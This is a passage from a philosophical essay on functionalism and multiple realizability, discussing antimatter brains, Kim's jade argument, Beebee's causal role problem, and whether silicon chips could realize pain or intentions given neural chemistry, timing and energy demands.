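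If the realizer is described as "an antimatter brain state", what causes the explosion depends on who else might have been in the chamber. Suppose the experimenters would otherwise have sent in an ordinary volunteer with the same intention, wearing an ordinary suit. Then the closest worlds without the antimatter realizer contain the intention but no explosion, so the relation is sensitive, and the intention and its antimatter realizer are both causes. If the experimenters had drawn lots between the antimatter subject and the ordinary volunteer, only the antimatter realizer would be a cause. If they had no ordinary volunteer and would otherwise have cancelled the experiment, both would be causes, but the relation would be sensitive only trivially.

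All these verdicts are somewhat odd, because the neurons never touch the glass. Radio waves are the same for matter and antimatter, so an antimatter person could use radio to control an arm of ordinary matter, which would lift the ordinary glass safely. An ordinary person controlling an antimatter arm by radio would blow the glass up. In both cases, the outcome depends on the hand's material, not the brain's. In the chamber, the brain and hand are made of the same kind of matter only because they belong to one body. The explosion therefore depends on the realizer of the intention only if that realizer includes the hand.

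### What belongs to the realizer

In *Two Views of Realization*, Wilson (2001) argues that many realizers extend even further. He attributes two theses to the standard view. The sufficiency thesis is that a realizer guarantees the state it realizes. The constitutivity thesis is that a realizer consists entirely of physical states inside the individual that has the realized state. Wilson contends that typically no single realizer satisfies both.

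Biological fitness is one of his examples. An organism's fitness includes its chance of survival, and two physically identical organisms can have different chances because they live in different places. "It has a 0.7 probability of surviving" is meaningless unless it refers, at least implicitly, to an environment. The organism's internal state alone therefore does not guarantee its level of fitness, and a state that does must include something outside the organism, roughly its niche.

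The ability to lift glasses is similar. The antimatter person's body can be in the same state in front of an antimatter glass and an ordinary one, but it can lift only the antimatter glass. So the state of the body alone does not guarantee the ability to lift the glass on the table. That ability also depends on what the glass is made of, and the glass is outside the person.

Wilson uses Shoemaker's distinction between core and total realizers to sort what a state needs. The core realizer of a blood pressure of 120/80 is the condition of the heart and arteries, and its total realizer also includes the rest of the circulatory system. The oxygen in the air is only a background condition, because the system needs it to work but it is not part of the system. Wilson calls a total realizer *wide* if it extends beyond the individual, and *radically wide* if even its core does. Social actions such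 as signing a cheque have radically wide realizers, because the pen and paper are part of the action, not just its setting.

If lifting a glass is an action of this kind, the glass belongs to the realizer too. The antimatter person realizes the action at home, but nobody realizes it in the chamber, because no glass goes up. The explosion there happens instead of the lifting and is not an effect of it. The intention, by contrast, is present before the hand moves, and it can be present even if the hand never moves, as it was in the Caltech monkeys. So the intention has two possible realizers with different results, but the action does not.

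### Where a causal role ends

For a functionalist, how much the surroundings matter to the intention depends on how far the relations that define it extend. A *narrow* role ends at the nerves or muscles, so an intention to lift a glass is, among other things, a state that tends to send certain signals to the arm. A *world-involving* role extends to the glass, so the intention is a state that tends to make glasses rise.

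If the role is defined narrowly, the antimatter state in the chamber is plainly an intention to lift the glass, because it has the same effects on the nerves and muscles as it had at home. What happens to the glass is a further effect, which can vary with the material without casting doubt on whether the intention is present.

A world-involving role raises a difficulty, because in our surroundings the antimatter person's state never makes a glass rise. A functionalist could say that the person therefore doesn't intend to lift the glass, but it is more plausible that the state's tendency to make a glass rise concerns the surroundings in which the person normally acts. An ordinary person can intend to lift a glass even if somebody has glued it to the table. And if the antimatter person couldn't have the intention here, someone who intended to lift a glass at home would lose the ability to form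 such an intention on entering the chamber, even if nothing in the brain had changed and the person hadn't noticed the move.

The appeal to normal surroundings works for someone who grew up among antimatter things, but it is unclear how it applies to an antimatter person whom engineers assembled in the chamber an hour ago and who has never left it. The two people's brains could be in exactly the same state. A functionalist who wants to say that both have the intention, whatever their history, has a reason to prefer the narrow role.

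Pain looks easier, because everything in its simple functionalist definition, from the injury to the wince, is within the body. Wilson thinks the realizer of pain is inside the individual, because the system that detects injury is. But he adds that pain has a wide realizer if we define it by its causes and effects and some of these are outside the body, as he thinks common sense implies.

Wilson also objects that when the Ramsey method defines mental states together, a state's total realizer includes whatever realizes the whole theory. If any part of the theory extends into the world, every state it defines, including pain, has a wide realizer. Giving pain and belief separate theories doesn't avoid this, because the theory of pain mentions belief and the theory of belief will almost certainly mention pain. Wilson concludes that the method obscures a real distinction between states with wide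 realizers and states without them. A functionalist could instead accept that pain is wide in this technical sense and still state pain's own defining relations narrowly.

Wilson objects to keeping realizers inside the body by counting everything outside the skin as background. With enough help from the background, he argues, almost anything could realize almost any state. One neuron firing could count as the total realizer of pain, of anxiety or of the belief that trees are green, if we put everything else that was needed into the background. He thinks we discover a system's boundaries rather than choose them, as physiologists discovered what belongs to the digestive system.

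That is convincing for digestion but helps less with the radio-controlled arm, which could count as part of the system that realizes the person's intentions or as a tool the person uses. Wilson expects few cases with more than one good candidate for "the" relevant system, but his evidence comes from the organs of actual animals, whose parts evolved and grew together. When engineers have assembled the parts, there may be several equally good ways to draw the system's boundary. Replacing the arm's antimatter with steel changes the intention's realizer if the arm is part of it, but changes only the person's surroundings if the arm is a tool.

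## Whether realizer-dependent effects count against multiple realizability

Multiple realizability seems safe even if two physical states said to realize the same mental state have different effects. A functionalist can argue that if the effect that varies is one of the mental state's defining relations, the physical state that lacks it doesn't realize the mental state at all. Otherwise, both physical states realize the mental state, and one has a further effect that the other lacks.

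### Trying the dilemma on pain

Suppose injury puts a Martian into a state that never tends to make it wince, worry or want relief. On the simple functionalist definition, this state is not pain, so it can't be a case of pain with unusual effects.

But the defining relations are only tendencies. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, remarks that on a good day she can have a blood test without wincing, although it still hurts. Two states can also share a tendency and differ on a particular occasion. Suppose a human and a Martian stub their toes after taking a drug that prevents pain from making humans wince but does not work on Martians. Only the Martian winces. Wincing is a defining effect of pain, and here it depends on the realizer, yet both are in pain because both of their states normally cause wincing. The dilemma therefore works only for tendencies, not for single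 occasions.

Whether such effects count against multiple realizability also depends on how much the definition of a mental state includes. Suppose unpredictable sharp pains make humans anxious but leave Martians calm. If the definition of pain includes this effect, Martians never feel pain. The difference may also keep them from sharing other mental states with humans. Kim (1992) points out in a footnote to *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that if functionalists define all mental states together from one total psychological theory, humans and Martians can't share any mental state unless the whole theory is true of both. A functionalist who wants to allow that many kinds of creature feel pain therefore has a reason to keep the definition short.

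A short definition of pain leaves out many of its effects, and some of these plainly depend on human anatomy. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, describes pilots in the unpressurized planes of the Second World War who felt toothache from old dental work. The air in their sinuses had expanded and stimulated the lining of the nose, which revived pains from dental treatment done without local anaesthetic. Nobody would include this effect in the definition of pain, and a creature without sinuses could still be in pain. The dilemma gives the right answer here. But if most of what psychologists discover about pain is like the pilots' toothache, we learn little about pain in general by studying human pain.

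### Pain and jade

In his 1992 paper, Kim uses this problem to argue that if mental states have several realizers, which he does not dispute, then a state such as pain is not a scientific kind and there are no laws about pain as such.

Kim's model is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade, all green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. We have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite, so we should no longer regard "jade is green" as well confirmed. In Kim's terms, jade is not *projectible*, meaning that observing some samples doesn't justify predictions about the rest.

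Block gives a medical version. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also "has arthritis or lupus". If their cases counted as evidence that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, we would have evidence that it helps people with lupus without having given it to any of them.

Kim asks us to imagine that psychologists have confirmed the following law in humans: "Sharp pains administered at random intervals cause anxiety reactions." It holds because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so Kim sees no reason to expect the law to hold for Martians too. His direct argument has four premises:

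1. Pain has different physical realizers in different kinds of creature.
2. The causal powers of each instance of pain are identical with the causal powers of its realizer on that occasion. Kim calls this the *causal inheritance principle*.
3. The realizers in different kinds of creature have different causal powers.
4. Sciences group things into kinds by similarity of causal powers.
5. So instances of pain with different realizers belong to different kinds, and pain is not itself a scientific kind.

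Kim takes the first premise from his opponents, and the third is his reading of their claim that the realizers are physically very different. He defends the second by saying that otherwise new causal powers would "magically emerge" at the mental level, which would violate causal closure. Many philosophers accept the fourth, including Jerry Fodor, Kim's main opponent here.

Kim thinks that human psychology can have laws, which neuroscience may explain, and that Martian psychology can too, but that no single science covers both. He doesn't conclude from this that psychology is a pseudo-science like alchemy. Human and Martian pains have in common that they fit the concept of pain, as jadeite and nephrite both fit the concept of jade.

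### Laws about money, and kinds that ignore some powers

Kim was responding to Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), which defends laws about things with nothing physical in common. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, so a physical description of all possible payments would be a list of very different things, but that doesn't affect whether Gresham's law is true. Fodor also says that laws outside physics typically have exceptions, so a few realizers that lack one of pain's usual effects need not refute a law about pain.

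Gresham's law is a good reason to doubt Kim's conclusion, but it does not identify a false premise or explain why such different things would obey one law. Block reports a later reply in which Fodor distinguishes open from closed lists of realizers. Jade's list is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas pain's is open because pain could have realizers that do not yet exist, such as silicon ones. Block thinks this helps Kim, because it is even harder to generalize over an open list. Fodor also asked why, if physics is complete, there is "anything except physics". Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, argues that Fodor's view does answer this question if it is understood as a claim about the world and not just about our knowledge of it, but that the answer is "immensely implausible".

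McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, finds a gap in Kim's argument. Kim's premises imply that *some* way of classifying pains by their causal powers separates those with different realizers, but he needs *every* such classification to separate them. A science can group things by some of their powers and ignore the rest. Astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore their chemistry. Computer scientists treat a variable in a running program as one thing, even though it may be stored in different memory locations, in fast memory or on disk, and compressed or uncompressed.

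The antimatter case supports McClamrock. If we count all causal powers, an ordinary person's C-fibres and an antimatter person's belong to different kinds, because only the antimatter ones would annihilate on contact with ordinary air. The two kinds would then need separate sciences of pain, even though we could expect almost everything psychologists know about ordinary humans to hold for antimatter humans living in an antimatter environment. Kim can reply that his fourth premise requires only similar powers. But then he has to say which similarities matter, and a psychologist can answer that similarity in the power to annihilate air does not.

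Other critics reject the causal inheritance principle. Jessica Wilson holds that each instance of a mental property has only some of its realizer's causal powers and adds no new ones. Her view is also consistent with the dilemma. An instance of pain would have its realizer's power to cause wincing but not the power to trigger a particular electrode.

*Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018) describes Wilson's view and goes further, arguing that some realized properties have powers that their realizers lack. One example is the geometry of a water molecule, whose two bonds meet at about 104.5°. A model made of three plastic balls can have the same geometry, so the geometry has more than one realizer. The paper argues that we cannot explain why water molecules line up in an electric field without mentioning this geometry. But it accepts causal inheritance for properties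 defined entirely by their causal roles, so this objection does not help a functionalist about pain.

### Why different realizers may share further effects

McClamrock shows only that pain *could* be a useful kind. All realizers of pain share its defining effects, but only because the definition requires them to. A science of pain needs them to share other effects. Block uses sleeping drugs to illustrate the problem. Secobarbital and diazepam both cause sleep but differ chemically. If secobarbital were the only sleeping drug we had tested, and it caused cancer, we would have little reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer too.

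Block replies to Kim that realizers of mental states probably have more in common than realizers of "causes sleep". One reason is his *Disney Principle*, which says that the laws of nature limit what can think and talk in reality, although teacups do both in Disney films. Block guesses, for example, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. If there are only a few ways to build a thinker, thinkers will resemble one another in ways that the definition of thinking doesn't require.

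The other reason is that natural selection, learning and design can give different realizers the same effects. Pens work in many ways, but manufacturers make them all from materials that ink doesn't dissolve. Children learn fractions from different teachers by different methods and end up with much the same understanding. Block says these processes on their own produce rather superficial similarities, since natural selection favours any eye that works. But the laws of nature also limit the ways to achieve the favoured effects. Every eye that forms images, for example, needs a transparent material to let the light in.

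Block's best example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on generalization. Someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will try others that resemble it. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new item like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The pattern holds for pigeons perceiving colours and people perceiving Morse code. Shepard also showed that, under simple assumptions about an animal's needs and environment, a good engineer would build in the same curve. Block therefore expects the same pattern in other evolved creatures, whatever their brains are made of.

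Pain is a harder case because nobody knows which of its effects evolution selected and which are by-products, though stories about this are easy to invent. Block first suggests that selection would favour pain that distracts us, because we would then attend to its source. But someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle. Unpredictable pains may or may not make Martians anxious for the same evolutionary reasons that they make humans anxious.

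Block concludes that being a kind is relative and a matter of degree. Perception is a good kind for predicting how creatures generalize, but a poor one for predicting whether amputees will feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand. That happens in humans because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. He grants that there is probably no science of all *possible* perception, as Kim claims.

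This is a reasonable answer to Kim, but how much of psychology it saves depends on how tightly the laws of nature limit the ways to build a mind, and Block says we do not know how tightly they do. The near-symmetry between matter and antimatter is enough to give the antimatter person the same psychology as ours, without selection or design.

### Corkscrews

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro disputes an assumption both sides have made so far, that a difference in physical makeup is enough for a difference in realizer. According to *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*, his and Thomas Polger's test for genuine multiple realization is whether the function is performed in a different way, which they explain using corkscrews. An aluminium waiter's corkscrew and a steel one both pull the cork using a lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, so they are not two realizers of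 the function of a corkscrew. A winged corkscrew should count as a different realizer because it uses two arms that turn gears.

A waiter's corkscrew made of antimatter would not be a second realizer of the corkscrew's function, because it would pull antimatter corks in exactly the way a steel one pulls ordinary corks. Its inability to open an ordinary bottle is a failure to perform the function, not another way of performing it. For the same reason, an antimatter brain would not be a second realizer of human pain. This fits McGinn's definition of C-fibres, on which an antimatter person has them too.

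Whether a difference in material makes two objects different realizers depends on the function. If the function is to destroy walls, a heavy steel wrecking ball and an antimatter ball count as different realizers, because the first works by momentum and the second by annihilation. The size of the difference in two objects' further effects is a poor guide to whether they are different realizers. Replacing an object's matter with antimatter changes its further effects more than almost any other substitution, yet an antimatter corkscrew doesn't count as a different realizer from an ordinary one.

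Carl Gillett objects that rigidity itself has several realizers. A corkscrew has to be rigid, and aluminium and steel are rigid because of different underlying properties, so Gillett counts the two waiter's corkscrews as different implementations. He could perhaps say the same of antimatter, since positrons and electrons have opposite charges. The disagreement is about how much detail to include when describing how a thing works, since the two corkscrews work in the same way when described as levers but not when described atom by atom.

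Fewer cases qualify as multiple realization under a strict test, which is a problem for anyone who wants psychology to be independent of physics. *Comments and criticism on multiple realization and the special sciences*, a reply to Shapiro, points out that the usual argument for this independence relies on multiple realization being common, so Shapiro can't use it.

### Can a state cause the effects that define it?

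In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", the power to make people sleep. If pain is by definition a state that tends to cause wincing, "he winced because he was in pain" may seem to explain just as little.

Beebee calls this the *Causal Role Problem*. She argues that, on some standard assumptions, role functionalism makes mental properties *epiphenomenal*, meaning they make no causal contribution to anything. According to the exclusion argument, the realizer leaves nothing for a mental property to cause. Beebee thinks difference-making accounts such as List and Menzies's are a promising answer to that argument but do not solve the Causal Role Problem.

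Beebee's reason is that some properties pass the tests for difference-making without being causes. Suppose Jagbir smiles at Jake, and he smiles back. Jagbir also has the property of smiling or climbing Everest. If she had lacked it, she would not have smiled, and neither would Jake. But only her smile made him smile. Another example is a "letter-maker", defined as anything in a state that typically causes letters to appear on Beebee's screen and typically results, at least in part, from her being at the computer. Her cat, Fang, steps on the "k" key and a "k" appears. If Fang had not been a letter-maker, there would have been no "k". But the paw on the key already explains the letter, so adding "being a letter-maker" as a cause would count the same cause twice. Beebee argues that the same is true of any property defined by its causal role, such as pain.

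An older objection was that pain can't cause wincing because the definition of pain makes the connection necessary, whereas causes and effects are connected only contingently. Beebee thinks the word "typically" may answer that objection, since someone can be in pain without wincing. It doesn't answer her own objection, which applies even when the connection is contingent. Fang, for example, could have been a letter-maker and missed the key.

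She considers three replies:

- **Realizer functionalism.** If pain in humans just is C-fibre stimulation, it causes wincing like any other physical state. Beebee replies that this abandons non-reductive physicalism. She also doubts that it solves the problem, because we can still ask whether the state causes wincing by being C-fibre stimulation or by playing the pain role.
- **Pain supports reliable predictions.** Louise Antony argues that this separates mental properties from artificial ones such as smiling or climbing Everest. Beebee answers that "fatal" supports reliable predictions too. Fatal accidents always kill, but nobody dies *because* the accident was fatal.
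- **Pain has several defining conditions.** Pettit argues that this makes pain sufficiently distinct from any one of its effects to be able to cause it. Beebee replies that a merely contingent connection is not enough. Sending a speaker an invitation is a potential cause of a seminar, and a cancelled train could still prevent the seminar. But the invitation's *being a potential cause* does nothing to bring the seminar about.

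A follower of List and Menzies can also reply that the charge of counting twice assumes that the realizer is already a cause. On their account, the exact firing pattern in the monkey example does not cause the reach, so the intention is not a second cause alongside it. Beebee could respond that the average firing rate causes the reach, so the reply is strongest where the realizers share no such coarser property.

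Her argument also seems stronger for the effects that define a functional property than for its other effects. Suppose customs officers seize a drug because it is a hallucinogen, and would have seized any other hallucinogen. Being seized by customs is not part of the definition of "hallucinogen", so this explanation isn't empty in the way Molière's is. Beebee's conclusion still covers all the effects of a functional property, because she thinks such properties are the wrong sort of thing to be causally relevant.

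She does not find this conclusion alarming. Particular mental *events* still cause behaviour, because each is also a physical event. Mental explanations are still informative. Saying that someone shouted "ouch" because of pain rules out that he was acting in a play or looking for sympathy. And we can still influence people through their beliefs. If Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, we can hurry her by showing her the timetable, without knowing anything about her neurons.

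If Beebee is right, no mental property is a realization-sensitive or realization-insensitive cause, but what happens when someone is in pain can still depend on the pain's physical realizer.

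## Whether silicon can supply the causal relations that define a mental state

Two of the earlier results leave open whether a chip could realize an intention or a pain, though they may seem to favour silicon. The monkey reaches for its target whichever exact pattern of firing realizes its intention, and an antimatter person living among antimatter things should think and act much as we do.

The result about the monkey concerns only the closest alternatives, which are slightly different firing patterns in the same neurons. A monkey with chips instead of neurons exists only in a much more remote possible world, so it does not affect that result.

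The antimatter person is also remote, but the near-symmetry between matter and antimatter gives us good reason to expect a match. If we swapped every particle in a brain for its antiparticle, practically every causal relation inside the brain would have a counterpart, whether we described the brain by region, neuron or molecule, so we would not have to decide which relations matter.

No similar swap turns nerve tissue into silicon, even though silicon is just below carbon in the periodic table. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) remark in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that a silicon copy of a human being would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. Engineers building a silicon brain would pick out some of our brain's causal relations, such as which neurons excite which others, and design circuits whose parts stand in the same relations, rather than copy the brain atom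 by atom. The circuits and the brain would work differently at finer grains.

A *functional isomorph* of a system is another system whose parts stand in the same causal relations at a stated grain. An antimatter brain would be a functional isomorph of ours at practically every grain, but a silicon brain could be one only at coarser grains. Silicon still has an advantage in our surroundings, because a robot with a silicon controller can pick up an ordinary glass and an antimatter person can't.

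### The conditional argument for silicon

Let M be a mental state. The functionalist's case that silicon could realize it runs as follows:

1. A system is in M if and only if it has a state that stands in certain causal relations, described at a certain grain. What the system consists of makes no further difference.
2. The laws of nature allow a silicon system to have a state that stands in those relations at that grain. (This is the empirical premise.)
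3. So the laws of nature allow a silicon system to be in M.

The conclusion follows only if both premises use the same grain. A very coarse grain makes the empirical premise easy to defend but the functionalist one hard to believe. If pain were just a state that damage causes and that makes a system move away, a toy robot with a bumper could be in pain. A finer grain excludes the toy robot but may also exclude the silicon brain.

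The critics discussed here attack the empirical premise. They claim that a system's makeup affects what it does, as IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* explains in the case of consciousness. They don't claim that a chip could do everything a brain does and still lack a mind because it is made of the wrong stuff.

### What a neuron does besides firing

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts that causal roles define mental states, but thinks Putnam's bet on multiple realizability was worse than it looked, because a function limits what can perform it. For example, the brain's greyish pink colour is not one of its functional properties, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. A green functional duplicate of the brain would then be physically impossible.

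Cao argues that neuroscience has shown that a neuron does much more than add up the signals it receives and either fire or not. A chip could easily perform that simpler role.

Timing is part of what defines many mental states, because they depend on quick responses and on keeping in step with events. A state that made someone duck ten seconds after seeing a ball coming would be a poor candidate for the fear of being hit. Neurons also respond to some chemicals that bypass the synapses, the junctions where one neuron normally signals to another, and spread through the surrounding tissue. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control the startle response.

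A neuron also changes itself, and Cao counts these changes as part of its output because they affect how it responds next time. She allows that copying only a few hundred milliseconds of activity may not require reproducing the slower changes involved in learning. But neurons also adapt to a stimulus within that time. According to Campero and colleagues, a replacement part would have to modify itself constantly and respond to many chemicals, with a sensitivity that varied from place to place and depended on the neuron's history.

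Finally, the brain's signaling overlaps with its energy supply. Cells use a molecule called ATP to store and deliver energy, and neurons also use it to signal to one another. Adenosine, which is left over when cells break down ATP, has its own receptors. Cao attributes this overlap to evolution and contrasts it with the single-purpose functions in the usual examples of multiple realizability.

As with the corkscrew, a role is likely to have fewer realizers the more finely we specify it, because each added clause, such as "changes with use", rules out some realizers or none. If the clauses were independent, an engineer could add a separate part for each one. But when one molecule has several jobs, changing how it does one is likely to disturb the others.

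But a smaller set may still include silicon. An antimatter brain satisfies every clause that Cao could add to a mental state's role, so a detailed role doesn't by itself rule out every unfamiliar material. Refuting the empirical premise for a given mental state would require finding a clause that silicon can't satisfy and showing that that clause belongs to the state's role. Cao limits her doubts to the whole collection of mental states in ordinary life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and she cites artificial neural networks as relatively successful alternative realizations of some of them.

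### Similar to a degree

Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion through a more general argument in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, and credits discussions with Cao. He argues that a machine with different hardware from a human brain would also do different things, though philosophers often imagine one that has all the brain's functional properties and differs only in hardware. He accepts that the machine might perceive and learn in some broad sense, and describes such processing as "not fake, but it's different".

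Part of the difference comes from metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a cell alive. It takes place in water at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where water molecules hit every larger molecule trillions of times per second. These forces are much stronger than any the cell's parts can exert, so the parts work by steering random motion in useful directions. *Minds, machines, and molecules* sums up the relevant features as the scale, context and stochasticity (randomness) of living activity. A living system also changes slightly whenever it does something, whereas engineers design computers so that running a program alters the hardware as little as possible.

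In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) questions whether the idea of "a perfect functional duplicate" makes sense. Suppose a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or an arm rises a millimetre higher. He thinks it is a mistake to ask how exact the timing must be for the copy to be perfect, because there are only degrees of similarity. This is right for silicon, but the antimatter brain comes very close to being a perfect duplicate, because its timing should match ours to well below a millisecond.

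Godfrey-Smith also thinks that a diagram of a brain's connections leaves out an important kind of activity, slow electrical rhythms that involve many cells at once. His main evidence comes from fruit fly experiments in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. In one experiment, flies saw a large object and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity mostly matched the large object's flicker. The experimenters then paired the small object with light that switched on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster brain rhythm, of 20 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized with its flicker.

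The experiment shows that the rhythm accompanies attention, but not that attention depends on it. The rhythm could be a by-product of the signals that produce attention. To find out, someone would have to disturb the rhythm while leaving the signals between neurons unchanged, and see whether the fly still attended to the object.

### Nitric oxide at two grains

Nitric oxide shows why it matters how finely the causal relations are specified. Some neurons produce this small molecule when they are active. An ordinary transmitter crosses a narrow gap to a receiving cell, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and spreads in all directions. It can therefore affect nearby cells that have no synapse with the neuron that produced it.

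At a coarse grain, we can say that activity in neuron A changes how readily other cells respond, and that the change is greater in closer cells. Suppose A produces nitric oxide steadily, and the gas disappears at a constant rate as it spreads. Its concentration at a distance r from A is then proportional to

e^(−r/λ) / r, where λ = √(D/k)

Here D measures how fast the gas spreads and k how fast it disappears. Suppose, using round figures, that D is 3,000 square micrometres per second and the half-life is one second. Then λ is about 66 micrometres, and a cell 50 micrometres from A is exposed to about four times as much nitric oxide as a cell 100 micrometres away. A computer can calculate these concentrations and adjust each artificial neuron to match, or a circuit designer can have each unit send its neighbours a signal that weakens with distance. In both cases, activity in one unit really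 changes how other units respond.

The designer can't leave the gas out. *Is the mind a program?* points out that a coarse-grained simulation works only if the coarse facts about the brain now are enough to predict the coarse facts a moment later. Suppose the same neurons are firing in two brains, but one brain has more nitric oxide around neuron A because A has just been very active. The neurons in the two brains may soon fire differently, so a list of which neurons are firing is not enough. Adding the concentration of nitric oxide in each small region might be enough, without tracking individual molecules.

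Described at a fine grain, A releases a gas that passes through membranes and reacts with whatever its chemistry allows. Among other things, nitric oxide relaxes the walls of blood vessels, which changes the supply of oxygen and glucose to the neurons. Blood vessels also produce nitric oxide, and Cao cites research on how it signals from the vessels to nerve fibres. An antimatter brain full of antinitric oxide would also satisfy this fine-grained description, but no arrangement of transistors would. A hot chip may speed up its own cooling fan, but that is similar only at a coarse grain.

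Does the role of a mental state include the fine description or only the coarse one? Some mental states involve learning, such as coming to fear a flame. If an experimenter stopped an animal's neurons from producing nitric oxide and the animal no longer learned to fear the flame, the gas would evidently contribute to this kind of learning. But that wouldn't show that the signal has to be a gas. To test that, the experimenter would need to replace nitric oxide with another signal that had the same reach and timing, and see whether the animal learned.

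In one respect, a single silicon neuron in a living brain would be harder to build than an entire silicon brain. The living cells around it respond to nitric oxide, so the silicon neuron would have to release and detect the actual gas. In an all-silicon brain, voltages could replace the gas. Ned Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, says that slowly spreading transmitters and the direct channels between some neurons may be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space".

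### Half a gigawatt

Real time and a small space both cost energy. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that this undermines the view that thinking doesn't depend on any particular material:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
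4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that this is only a sketch, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A. A pocket calculator's work depends on its battery in that sense, since a different battery changes how long it runs, but the battery doesn't affect whether 7 × 8 comes out as 56. Similarly, a new material could change how much power a brain needs, which would be a further effect, without changing any relation that defines a mental state.

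The difference in power can be large, according to Thagard's figures. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, which is only about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate from Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of 2020, which is 25 million times the brain's consumption and as much as a nuclear power plant produces.

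Brain-like chips need much less power. Thagard describes IBM's TrueNorth chip, which has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so matching it would take 86,000 chips and about 6 kilowatts, roughly 300 times the brain's consumption. This calculation understates the power needed, because the chips' neurons are much simpler than living ones and it leaves out the power for connecting the chips. It still shows that a different design in silicon can use far less than half a gigawatt.

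So the figures show what resources silicon would need, not that it can't supply the causal relations. Thagard largely agrees. He writes that his argument doesn't make artificial intelligence impossible and that substrate independence is not always false, only that nobody can take it for granted. He compares replacing the brain's parts with the history of artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, and decades later patients still received artificial hearts only as temporary replacements, partly because of problems with durability and power supply. That history is a good reason to expect difficulties, but artificial hearts do perform the heart's function of pumping blood.

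The resources a silicon system needs could prevent it from having a mental state in two ways. The first is by making it too slow. Alfredo Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, gives the example of a self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds. If a mental state's role includes reacting in time, a system that is too slow doesn't have that state. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. Simulating every protein in a brain might therefore be physically impossible in the time and space available. This counts heavily against copying the brain molecule by molecule on a computer, but much less against a coarser copy.

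The other way is for energy use to be part of a state's role. Adenosine, some of which comes from ATP the brain has used, builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy. If sleepiness is by definition a state that follows long activity and tends to produce sleep, a chip with a timer might have something like it. If sleepiness has to result from the system using up its own fuel, a timer is not enough. A battery-powered robot that slowed down as its charge ran low would come closer, so even this finer relation doesn't obviously require glucose.

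### How exact must the copy be?

A functionalist can answer Cao and Godfrey-Smith by insisting that the causal role that defines a mental state is coarse. The simple definition of pain doesn't include ions or astrocytes, which on this view are just how human brains produce the defining effects.

This reply is sound if psychologists can explain pain at that grain, but it creates a problem for people who want silicon to be an example of *multiple* realization. Cao mentions William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's argument that human and octopus brains, described as coarsely as we usually describe pain, have as much in common as human and octopus pain. If we describe the brains finely, we should also describe pain finely, and then human and octopus pain may have different roles. Likewise, at a grain coarse enough for a chip and a brain to share a role, they may also count as the same kind of mechanism,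 such as a network of units that excite and inhibit one another. The chip and the brain would then realize the same state in much the same way, just as aluminium and steel corkscrews remove corks in much the same way.

Another reply is that brains tolerate a lot of variation. According to Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that random noise affects everything a brain does, so its output on any occasion could have fallen anywhere within a certain range. A chip whose output falls within the same range does as well as the brain can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that this noise is one of the ways living systems differ from computers. Neurons also change as they work, so small differences between the brain and the chip would build up over time, and comparing single outputs would miss this buildup.

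Differences between the chip and the original brain would build up, but so would differences between two possible futures of one brain. If the noise in someone's brain had been different this morning, many details of its activity would be different by this evening, but the person would still be able to feel pain. So a chip's drift from what the original brain would have done doesn't show that it has lost any mental state. The chip must drift only in ways a brain might have. This requirement is more demanding than Chalmers's condition, because the chip must also copy how neurons change with use.

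Noise also limits how finely a mental state's causal role can reasonably be defined. If a delay of one millisecond were enough to stop a state from being pain, noise would keep almost everyone from being in pain more than once. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the stable patterns in a living system to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. Cao agrees that a description of such patterns in the brain would be worth having, but is less confident that other materials could satisfy any such description.

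A third reply is that much of the criticism is about programs on ordinary computers, and silicon doesn't have to work the way those computers do. ASBMB's *Making computer chips act more like brain cells* explains that ordinary computers work one step at a time and constantly move data between the processor and a separate memory. Santora (2020), in *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, reports on a silicon chip that functions much like a live neuron, though it is a quarter of the size of a postage stamp, far larger than a neuron.

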